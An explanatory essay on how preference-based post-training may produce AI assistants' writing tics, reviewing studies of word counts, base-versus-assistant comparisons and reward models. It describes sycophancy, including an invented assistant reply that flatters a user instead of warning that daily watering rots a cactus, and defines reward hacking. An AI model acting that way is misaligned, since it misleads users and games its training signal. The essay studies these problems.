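# What the Writing Habits of AI Assistants Reveal About the Preferences Learned in Post-Training

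## How training can leave marks on an assistant's style

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use certain words, sentence patterns, layouts and even punctuation marks far more often than comparable human writers do. Each of these habits is a stylistic tic. A famous example is the word "delve." The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* includes a longer example from Alex Mahadevan, a journalist who teaches media literacy: "AI in journalism isn't just a tool, it's a revolution."

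After its first training, a language model only predicts text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further, largely on judgements about which of two answers is better. Those judgements can favour a manner of writing as well as a correct answer. Researchers are interested in assistants' writing habits because they may reflect what the judgements favoured. It is harder to tell whether the same judgements also distorted the substance of what assistants write, meaning how true it is, how confident it sounds and how readily it agrees with the user.

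Suppose a user mentions that she waters her cactus every morning and asks how to keep it healthy. An assistant might reply as follows (the reply is invented):

> What a thoughtful question! Caring for a cactus isn't just about water, it's about rhythm. Focus on light, drainage and patience. Keep in mind that every plant is different, so your results may vary. Would you like me to put together a weekly care schedule?

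The reply opens with a compliment. Its second sentence is a "not X but Y" contrast, though nobody had proposed X. It then gives a list of three, whose last item, patience, seems to be there only to bring the total to three. The stock hedge after the list could follow advice about any plant, and the reply closes with an offer of more work. These habits do little harm here, but the reply also compliments the user when it should have corrected her, because daily watering tends to rot a cactus's roots.

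Lambert's textbook on how developers train assistants, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists opening with "Certainly!" and hedging heavily among assistants' early tics. It also lists sycophancy, which goes beyond style because it means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

### From text predictor to assistant

An assistant starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict what comes next in a text. It learns this from an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web. A base model given the cactus question may well answer it, but it may also continue with more questions from an imaginary gardening forum, since that is also a likely continuation. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

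Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with example answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers. The model learns the format of a conversation and the writing style of whoever wrote the examples. If half of the examples end with an offer of further help, the model will tend to end many of its own answers the same way.

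Writing good examples is slow, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. Lambert gives this as a core reason for the next stage, collecting preference data. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. AI companies mostly buy this work from specialist vendors, and in Lambert's example a fairly small contract costs around $500,000, with the data arriving in weekly batches. Raters often record how strong their preference is. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used an eight-step scale in its early work. But developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain win for one answer before training. A slight preference for an answer with a friendly first line then counts as much as a choice made because the other answer was dangerous.

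An answer can also win without being good, because it only has to beat the answer beside it, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. He also mentions prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer, where the compliments are, has a disproportionate effect on the choice.

Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The bridge between such numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, state in its modern form. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

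P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then d is 1 and A should win about 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that are alike except that one opens with a compliment, and they pick that one 60 times in 100. The score difference that fits these choices is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41, so a reward model that has learned them well will add about 0.41 for the compliment. Now suppose that leaving out the warning about root rot lowers an answer's score by 0.3. If the two effects add up, the flattering answer without the warning outscores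 the plain answer with it, and the formula predicts that raters will prefer the flattering one about 53 per cent of the time.

Training can leave marks on an assistant's style because it combines the different qualities of an answer into one score. Lambert's lecture slides, *Lecture 8*, describe preferences as multidimensional and "squashed into one number", including helpfulness and honesty. A survey of the statistics behind the method, which shares only its main title with his book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the reward as a hidden quantity that developers infer from noisy judgements by people who may disagree. Developers can't tell from a score which quality earned it. A reward-model bias is a tendency to score some feature up or down for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality, and the training procedure doesn't separate the effect of such a bias from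 the rest of the score.

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the assistant, which is called the policy at this stage. The policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Any trait that reliably raises the score becomes more common, whether or not anyone meant to reward it, and a slight preference in the data can grow into a strong habit. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

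### Training without a reward model, or without raters

Developers vary this sequence a good deal. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but defines an answer's score as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the starting model's. Training raises this score for the answers that raters chose, relative to the ones they rejected. If the data favors compliments, the policy learns that preference directly. There is no reward model to examine for it, although anyone who has both the policy and the starting model can calculate the implied scores.

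Language models can also partly replace the human raters. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs between one and ten dollars, while a judgement by an AI judge, a language model instructed to compare or grade answers, costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early version of the idea, a model judged answers against a list of written principles. Companies still use human data, but nobody outside them knows how much the newest assistants learned from people and how much from models.

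Many AI judges now work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how rubrics have moved from testing finished models to supplying the reward in training, and lists their faults. Rubrics leave out parts of what makes an answer good, sometimes reward the opposite of what they should, and contain overlapping criteria. Overlap could easily produce a stylistic tic, since a rubric with separate criteria for thoroughness, detail and full coverage may reward length three times. In the paper's own tests, splitting coarse criteria into finer ones and removing the faulty ones raised the accuracy of AI judges by up to 17.7 points on one benchmark.

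So the "preference" behind a tic need not be any person's taste. It may come from another model, or from a badly drafted list.

### From a tic to a bias of substance

To get from a habit of style to a hidden bias that also affects content, one has to argue through four links:

1. The assistant's output contains a tic.
2. Training rewarded the tic, in that answers with it scored higher than otherwise equal answers without it.
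3. The reward reflected a preference in the data, where raters or AI judges had chosen answers with the tic more often.
4. The same bias acts on substance, for instance by raising the score of an answer that reassures the user when it ought to correct her.

Anyone with enough text can check the first link by counting. Checking the second link requires access to the reward, which developers have but outsiders seldom do. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the strangely frequent use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality.

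Tom Juzek, a computational linguist, and Zina Ward, both of Florida State University, offer a specific hypothesis for the third link. In work reported by the Reuters Institute, they suggest that raters have subtle preferences for certain words and that training amplifies these preferences until readers notice. Wang and colleagues make a similar claim about layout and length. They hold that preference data contains these biases, that models learn to exploit them in training, and that this is "plausibly contributing" to the tics of leading models. They are right to be cautious, because the evidence they cite has more than one explanation. In open preference datasets the longer answer wins 56 to 63 per cent of the time, but longer answers may also contain more of what the user wanted, and a raw win rate cannot separate the two. A proper test would use counterfactual pairs, which are answers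 that differ in only one feature. It would also help to see the data behind the commercial assistants, but outsiders mostly have to work with substitutes. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, not even an open model has been released with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

The argument depends most on the fourth link, and there are reasons to take that link seriously even before looking at any experiment. The same raters judge style and substance, and a single score combines the two. Lambert thinks that wordiness and formatting habits get into the data for much the same reason as sycophancy does, which is that they reflect weaknesses in human judgement that the instructions to raters don't cover. He adds that wordiness and formatting are easier to detect. If he is right on both counts, these habits could serve as a warning of sycophancy.

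But two preferences can enter the data the same way without sharing a bias. A rater may like bulleted lists and still penalize every factual error she finds, and a reward model trained on her choices could learn the two preferences separately. In that case, the assistant's use of lists would be evidence that she likes lists, but of very little else.

Wang and colleagues offer a separate reason to care about style. They call style biases a litmus test for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. They argue that if developers cannot control something as simple as formatting, there is little reason to expect them to control anything more important. This argument concerns developers' control, so it would hold even if the bias towards lists had no connection with truthfulness.

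### Other places a tic can come from

Inferring a preference from a tic can also fail early, because the tic may have a source that has nothing to do with preferences. It can also have several sources at once. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already writes occasionally, so something else usually has to produce the first instances of a habit, such as complimenting the user, before a reward can make it more frequent.

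A tic can also come from the base model's training data. The web is full of advertising and corporate prose, in which human copywriters use phrases like "isn't just a tool, it's a revolution". If a base model shows the tic as strongly as the assistant does on comparable prompts, post-training did not create it. But that check has become harder to interpret. The Reuters Institute cites data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, indicating that AI wrote a narrow majority of new articles on the web. Recent base models have therefore been trained on a lot of assistants' prose, and they can pick up tics that an earlier model's reward produced.

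Example answers can also shape an assistant's style. If the guidelines for the people who write them ask for a warm tone and an offer of help at the end, the assistant will be warm and offer help. In that case, the habit comes from written instructions rather than a hidden bias.

An assistant can also pick up tics from another assistant. Anthropic's (2026) summary of how it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. A new model trained on an older model's answers can pick up the older model's turns of phrase, even if the new model's own reward model penalizes them or has no preference either way. The tic would then be evidence about the older model's training.

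Finally, a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation in its product, can change an assistant's habits without any training. Anthropic measures how often Claude acknowledges other points of view when it handles political requests, a habit similar to the stock hedge. Developers can use Claude without a system prompt, and in that setting Sonnet 5.5 did this slightly less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 5 (41.4 against 45.7 per cent). On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly across viewpoints, Sonnet 5.5 did it more often (60.2 against 52.9 per cent). Someone who knew the two models only from claude.ai would have concluded that the newer one's training had strengthened the habit, although the habit was slightly weaker without the system prompt.

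## Comparisons of AI and human text: what the habits are and how they change

Showing that an assistant has a tic requires counts from both its writing and comparable human writing. The main difficulty is finding comparable writing, because people's writing varies a great deal by subject, genre and period.

### Measuring a tic

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, measured the use of "rather than" in research papers. They work in natural language processing (NLP), the computer analysis of human language, and the phrase had begun to annoy them in papers they were reviewing. They took 200 NLP papers from 2019, before AI-assisted writing was common, and asked three OpenAI models to write full papers of about 6,400 words from only the titles and abstracts. The human and AI papers therefore share topics and genre.

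The human papers contain "rather than" 0.11 times per 1,000 words, or about once in 9,000 words. The papers by GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, contain it 1.98 times per 1,000 words. Dividing one rate by the other gives the ratio to human use:

1.98 / 0.11 = 18

Counting uses per paper would have given a ratio of about 23, because GPT-6 Sol's papers are also longer. The phrase occurs in all 200 of its papers and only 60 of the human papers, so a few unusual papers can't explain the difference.

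The ratio depends heavily on the baseline. When Zamaraeva and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 papers from 2026, the ratio dropped to about 2 (2.24 against 1.06 uses per 1,000 words). GPT-6 Sol used the phrase slightly more than before, but the baseline had risen nearly tenfold, most likely because many of the 2026 authors had help from an assistant, though nobody can tell how much of any one paper an assistant wrote.

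Web text is changing in the same direction. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 web pages through an AI detector for the Pew Research Center. More than a third of the pages in their July 2026 sample that were published after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after the release, the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction rose from 0.87 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.36 in early 2026, and em dashes rose from 5.79 to 11.19. These figures mix human and AI pages, so they don't measure any assistant's habits, but they are a reason to use human text from before ChatGPT as the baseline. An assistant that never changed would seem more human each year if it were compared with current web text.

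Comparing texts of different genres can be just as misleading. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted "not X but Y" and similar constructions in texts by three sizes of Claude and in human texts of seven genres. (Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect.) Claude's essays contain 22.0 of these constructions per 10,000 words, human essays 17.2, and human encyclopaedia articles 1.2. Comparing Claude's essays with the encyclopaedia articles gives a ratio of 18, as large as the one for "rather than", while comparing them with human essays gives only 1.3.

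Boggia found larger gaps in two other genres. Claude used the construction more often than human orators in speeches (33.5 times per 10,000 words against 14.9), but less often than people in informal answers to questions (1.3 against 8.2). *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, reports a similar dependence on genre. In essays, the median model uses product language, such as "elevate", at least three times as often as people do, but in emails, chat and social media posts it does so no more than people do.

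Boggia acknowledges in the preprint that these numbers are shaky. Most genres have only 17 to 28 short passages of Claude's writing, the human speeches include Lincoln's and Jefferson's, and neither gap would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running seven tests. The counting program also makes errors. Single words are easy to count, but a program that looks for "not" followed by "but" also picks up sentences that merely contrast two things. Boggia checked an Italian version against 206 passages that two people had labelled by hand. Only 45 per cent of the program's hits were real cases (its precision), and it found 52 per cent of the real cases (its recall). The two annotators agreed on only 66 per cent of the candidates.

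Precision was also much lower on human text (0.17) than on model text (0.82), because people mostly use the same words for plain contrast. If the English program, which Boggia did not validate, has these precision rates and misses the same share of real cases in both kinds of text, then the human counts are inflated nearly five times as much as Claude's. Correcting for this would raise the ratio for speeches from about 2 to about 11. The ratio for informal answers would rise from 0.16 to about 0.8, and most of Claude's apparent underuse there would disappear. The preprint therefore gives some evidence that Claude overuses the figure in speeches, but very little that it underuses it anywhere.

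The same kind of error can hide a real change. Zamaraeva and colleagues found "X, not Y" about four times as often in a large sample of 2026 papers as in one from 2019. But when GPT-6 Sol checked a sample of the matches, it classified only 38 per cent of those from 2019 as real cases, against 94 per cent of those from 2026. Multiplying each year's rate by its share of real cases gives about a tenfold increase, which is steeper than the increase in "rather than".

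A ratio also fails when people never use the word, because it requires dividing by zero. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares how people and a model continued 100,000 English texts. The model used "additionally" 421 times, and people never used it. The published scores match a common remedy, which is to add one half to each count before dividing and then take the logarithm. This puts "additionally" (421.5 / 0.5 = 843) well above "emphasize", which the model used 5,180 times and people 16 times (a ratio of 314). Adding two instead of one half would reverse the order. Rankings of the "most AI" words therefore depend partly on such choices, especially near the top, where the human counts are smallest.

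### Thousands of tics

Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, started without a list of habits to look for, unlike studies that count a chosen phrase such as "rather than". The study comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency, and also serves as publicity for the firm. But Graphite has made the articles and counts available to download, so readers can redo the analysis.

Graphite's September 2026 study compares 10,000 human articles from the web with 10,000 articles from each of nine models on the same topics. A program searched the AI articles for words, phrases of two or three words, and "frames", which are patterns with gaps of up to three words. It kept those that a model used at least twice as often as the human writers did, after adjusting for the amount of text and excluding rare items. Graphite found nearly 13,000 of these items, which it calls "tells".

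Many of the 13,000 entries overlap, so there are fewer separate habits than entries. The list for one model includes "this matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most", which could all reflect a single tendency to announce importance. The largest ratios also tend to be based on very few human uses. Claude Opus 5 uses "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often as people do. Graphite's online explorer includes frames that occur in as few as 120 of a model's articles, and for a frame that rare, a ratio of 105 would mean about one use in all the human text. Claude clearly overuses the frame, but the ratio could easily have been 50 or 200.

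The tics differ between developers, and 65 per cent of them count as specific to one family of models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often uses corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply", Claude Opus 5 uses superlatives such as "single most", and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro uses formal transitions such as "furthermore". The 65 per cent figure probably overstates how much the families differ, because it depends on a cut-off. A phrase that Claude uses 2.1 times as often as people do, and GPT 1.9 times as often, counts as specific to Claude.

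Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days after the study came out. An update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) added the new model, using 9,974 of the topics, and it shows how much the answer to "which model writes most like a person?" depends on the measure:

| | Human articles | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tics | – | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
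| Distance from human word frequencies (0 = identical) | – | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| "Mannered prose" score (0–100) | 6.65 | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |

Astra has the most tics and the least human distribution of words, yet it comes closest to people on mannered prose, which means metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. That score is itself the verdict of an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, and should carry less weight than the counts. (The judge did at least give its own prose the worst mark in the table.)

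Graphite's figures show only how these models write web articles by default. Franzen (2026) points out in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model received the same fixed prompt, with no instruction to write like a person or to avoid known tics. The figures could be quite different for, say, a chat about a failing marriage.

### How the habits change

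Assistants are losing their best-known tics. Graphite tracked 11 of them and found that their average strength fell by 21 to 50 per cent across the three families. Astra now uses words like "delve" and "landscape" 29 per cent less often than the human writers. Use of the em dash has fallen furthest. Opus 5 used it about as often as people did, at 2.92 times per 1,000 words, while Opus 5.5 uses it 0.015 times, or about once in 67,000 words. *SlopBench*, which used different texts, supports the general trend. The median model no longer exceeds the human rate in any genre for six of the sixteen classes of tic it scored, including three of the best known.

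But other habits have taken their place. Astra has slightly more tics than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 45 per cent of all the tics Graphite found in the two models occur in both. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra does, while Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. The most conspicuous new habit is what Graphite calls corrective framing, or describing things by what they aren't. Astra does this 12 times as often as human writers.

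The NLP papers confirm that this habit is recent, at least in OpenAI's models. For the 2019 topics, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, slightly less than the human authors. GPT-5.6 Sol used it 1.62 times and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times. The rate of "X, not Y" rose from almost zero in GPT-4o to 0.22 in GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.23 in GPT-6 Sol, compared with 0.04 for the human authors. GPT-4o's papers were about 1,500 words long, much shorter than requested, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference in rates.

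Claude's changes follow no obvious direction either. Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 does, and Opus 5.5 writes "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did. The count of tics has fallen with each version that Graphite tested, from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 2,548 in Opus 5.5. The latest drop was only 4 per cent, even though the em dash almost disappeared in the same version.

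Frequent corrections would not be a fault if assistants had more misconceptions to correct. *Not X, but When* (2026) tests this for the Mandarin version of "not X but Y" by checking whether the context gives any reason to reject X. It does in 63.6 per cent of the human uses but only 45.9 per cent of the models' uses. However, the sample has only 33 human uses, and the gap would vanish if six more of them had lacked such a reason. The people were also responding to different prompts from the models. For a more direct test in English, two of Zamaraeva and colleagues labelled uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate without knowing the source. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about one in ten of the 2026 uses, though they seldom agreed on which. The newer uses therefore seem worse as well as more numerous, but most are still ordinary English.

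Gregory Druck, who led the Graphite study, told Franzen that developers probably test for well-known tics and try to remove them, which may explain why the famous ones faded. His guess fits a 99 per cent fall in one punctuation mark between two versions whose total number of tics hardly changed. If he is right, a missing tic is poor evidence about an assistant's preferences, because a developer can suppress the em dash without changing whatever made it frequent, and the same preference may then appear as another habit that nobody tests for yet.

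GPT-6 Sol's revisions weakly support the idea that a preference survives when its usual wording disappears. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had the model rewrite its papers in response to a critical review, "rather than" fell slightly, from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. However, when they looked at individual sentences, they seldom found one construction replacing the other, so the model may have been adding new contrasts in new places.

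### Do assistants write alike?

A program can tell AI assistants apart by their writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five assistants from 2024: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to identify which assistant wrote each answer. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

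The models differ mostly in their choice of words. With the words of each answer in random order, the classifier still scored 88.9 per cent. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", and Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The classifier scored 73.1 per cent from layout alone, with every word blanked out. Scientific American reports a similar result for texts about diabetes, using a measure of stylistic distance. A smaller distance indicates that two sets of texts are more likely to share an author. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from ChatGPT's texts as a whole and 1.49 from Gemini's.

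Most of the evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two answers with the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. Answers by different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Sometimes the wording was identical, as when two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

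The comparison with random pairs is a problem because two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem about the sea, whoever wrote them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at answers to the same request that express clearly different ideas. These answers still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them passed 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers alike. Jiang and colleagues now say in their paper that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

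The criticism does not explain all of the effect, since the original answers score above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Neither team collected human answers as a baseline. If most people also compare time to a river, the models have merely learned a cliché. Finding out how much of the sameness is specific to AI would require putting the same question to a few hundred people.

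The two findings are compatible because the methods measure different things. A classifier can tell assistants apart by small differences, as long as they are consistent, and a measure of similarity can stay high in spite of them. These differences are not only in wording. Sun and colleagues' classifier still scored above 91 per cent after another model had paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese, so the content must differ too. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) shows both similarity and difference in one set of poems. Every model uses the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, but other favourites vary. "Quiet" appears in 66 per cent of the poems by GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and "world" in as many as 63 per cent of those by the Qwen3 family.

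Every developer trains on much the same web text, so a word that all models overuse may come from that text, or from tastes that most raters share. A habit found in only one family of models suggests that its developer did something differently. Graphite's figures suggest that, among current models, habits particular to one family outnumber shared ones, even allowing for the cut-off. A single human taste is therefore an unlikely explanation for AI prose, since it should have produced much the same habits in every model.

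### Tracing a habit to its source

Habits may also spread from one assistant to another. For each model in turn, Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on the others and had it assign the omitted model's answers to one of them. It attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and it tended to do the same with Claude's and Gemini's. The classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, so this could just mean that ChatGPT's style was the most average. It could also mean that the other developers had trained their models on text from ChatGPT.

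A small experiment shows that the second explanation is possible, because supervised fine-tuning alone can pass on a style. Sun and colleagues took base models from two families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and trained both on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. Before this training, a classifier could tell the two families' answers apart 96.5 per cent of the time. Afterwards its accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. They also trained two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

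This is why counts from finished assistants can't show which stage of training produced a habit. Boggia attributes such habits to promotional writing on the web and, above all, to learning from human preferences, which may reward emphatic phrasing. This is a reasonable guess, but the three models in the preprint all come from Anthropic and share its training methods, and Boggia had no base model to compare them with. Even the sudden loss of the em dash in Opus 5.5 could have come from a new reward, cleaner training examples or a different base model. Separating these possibilities requires comparing an assistant with the base model from which its developer made it.

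## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Meta publishes both the base and the assistant versions of its Llama models, so researchers can give both the same task and count how often each writing habit appears. A habit that appears only in the assistant version suggests an effect of post-training, while one that is equally strong in both comes from pretraining, the training that produces the base model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base models behind their leading assistants, so most of this evidence comes from Llama and a few fully open models.

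### Grammar and vocabulary

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of grammar. The study took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from academic papers to television scripts. Each model continued the first passage for 500 words in the same style, and the author's own second passage served as the baseline. A program then counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

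The Llama 3 base models used most of these features about as often as people did, but the assistants did not. Llama 3's assistants and OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at two to five times the human rate. They also used around 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations as people did. Nominalizations are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". Together, the clauses and nominalizations make a dense, noun-heavy style, which the assistants used even when they were supposed to continue informal speech.

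Vocabulary followed the same pattern. The larger Llama 3 assistant used "unease" 63 times as often as people did and "palpable" 47 times as often. Its base model's most overused words were "bananas" and "paperback", apparently because a few texts happened to repeat them. The smaller base model overused "Deborah" mainly because it wrote the name 308 times in one document. Model size made little difference. A classifier that could easily distinguish the assistants' writing from people's often confused the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 70-billion-parameter one.

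But some habits were present before post-training. Every version of Llama 3, base or assistant, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did, and used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" less often. GPT-4o did the opposite in both cases. Post-training probably didn't create Llama's habits, but it didn't remove them either.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, reached a similar result with 16 models and a collection of British English. They combined Biber's features into six dimensions, including one that runs from chatty and involved to informational. Because an author's style also varies within a text, they compared each model's distance from the human continuation with the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human style, with an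 average shift comparable to the difference between the halves. The assistant version failed completely on some texts, and its scores on two dimensions clustered around the same values whatever the style of the original.

AI detectors also distinguish assistants from base models. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of model the same human openings and kept only continuations of similar length. One detector, Pangram, flagged 98.5 per cent of the assistants' texts and 9.2 per cent of the base models'. Detectors are probably trained mostly on assistants' prose, so part of this gap may only reflect Pangram's weakness at recognising base models' text. But a measure that doesn't use detectors gave the same order. In all five genres, human text shared the longest strings of words with a large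 collection of pre-2023 writing, followed by the base models' text and then the assistants'.

Anand and colleagues then changed the assistants' internal representations, the long lists of numbers that encode text as a model writes. The researchers averaged these numbers over each assistant's texts and over its base model's texts, took the difference, and removed that component while the assistant was writing. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for eight of the eleven assistants. Much of what detectors recognize therefore depends on one fairly simple internal change. Because that change is an average over everything post-training did, we can't tell from it which part was responsible.

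### What else differs between the two versions

The main flaw of these comparisons is that post-training has several stages, so several things change at once. Reinhart and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether raters' preferences or the choice of training tasks produced the assistants' style, because the companies don't document the process well enough.

The two versions also need different prompts. Base models continue a text, but Milička and colleagues found that assistants tended to summarize it, rate it or answer the questions in it unless a system prompt asked for a continuation. That instruction can create apparent tics. For example, Llama 3's assistants overused the word "continuation" partly because they sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text". Prompts can also change a model's overall style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long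 system prompt from ChatGPT, its writing resembled that of newer models, such as GPT-4o, more than its own writing under a one-line prompt.

To get a base model to answer questions, researchers usually show it a few worked examples, and the model may copy their layout. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore runs each base model twice, once with the lists and bold type left in the examples and once with them removed. Base models also tend to repeat themselves endlessly. Anand and colleagues discarded these failures, which makes the comparison fairer but also makes the base models look better than they are.

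*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) measured how often models reuse the grammatical patterns of the previous speaker in a conversation. In all eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models, the assistant reused more of them than its base model did, and the odds of reusing a given pattern were 56 per cent higher overall. This apparent echoing was a side effect of post-training making the replies grammatically richer. The assistants' replies contained more grammatical patterns of every kind, and so had more chances to match. Among replies with equally many patterns, the assistants' odds were about 40 per cent lower than the base models'.

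Finally, base models also write differently from people. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports that even the base version of OLMo 1B, a small open model, differed from human text on 18 of 24 features of style, compared with 22 for the assistant version. The assistant's differences were far larger, and it put headings in nearly every text. If a base model has learned from other assistants' prose, subtracting its habits from those of its assistant version also removes some habits that post-training originally created. Milička and colleagues included davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, to avoid this problem, and compare it to steel made before the first atomic tests contaminated the supply.

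### The search for the cause of "delve"

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) examined why ChatGPT might overuse a particular group of words. In abstracts of biomedical papers, the use of "delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They found 21 words whose use had risen sharply for no obvious reason and that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, also overused when rewriting 10,000 abstracts from 2020.

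Juzek and Ward tested whether ChatGPT was repeating words that were common in its training text. OpenAI keeps that text secret, so they used biomedical abstracts, preprints, news and Wikipedia as substitutes. "Delves" occurred 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, but at most 3.2 times per million in the substitutes. They also tested a popular theory that the word came from the English of African raters, especially Nigerians, and found no national variety of English in which the 21 words were especially common. This second check is weak because most varieties in their corpus have only about a million words. A word as rare as "delve" might appear only once or twice in that much text, which is too few to reveal a modest national difference.

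The model's architecture or training algorithms might also favour certain words. Juzek and Ward couldn't build models to test this, so they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same architecture. They used the probabilities each version assigned to words to calculate how surprising the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were. They later repeated the test with newer Llama models. The table gives the score for ChatGPT's abstracts minus the score for the human ones, so a negative number means ChatGPT's prose was more predictable to the model.

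| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +0.017 | −0.165 |
| Llama 3 | +0.066 | −0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.016 | −0.078 |

In all three generations of Llama, post-training made ChatGPT's prose more predictable to the model, relative to human prose. Since the architecture didn't change, it can't explain the shift. Juzek and Ward conclude that fine-tuning and learning from human feedback may be important causes. They caution that the scores are for whole abstracts, so the shift may have little to do with "delve", and that Llama is only a stand-in for ChatGPT. The effect is also less than half as large in the newer models. ChatGPT's abstracts were already slightly more predictable than human ones to the base version of Llama 3.1, perhaps because Meta had trained it on web pages written partly with ChatGPT.

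Juzek and Ward also ran a pilot study to see whether raters like these words. They recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts of the same paper, one with several of the 21 words and one without. When the version with the words had "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other version about 58 per cent of the time. For the other pairs, the split was close to even.

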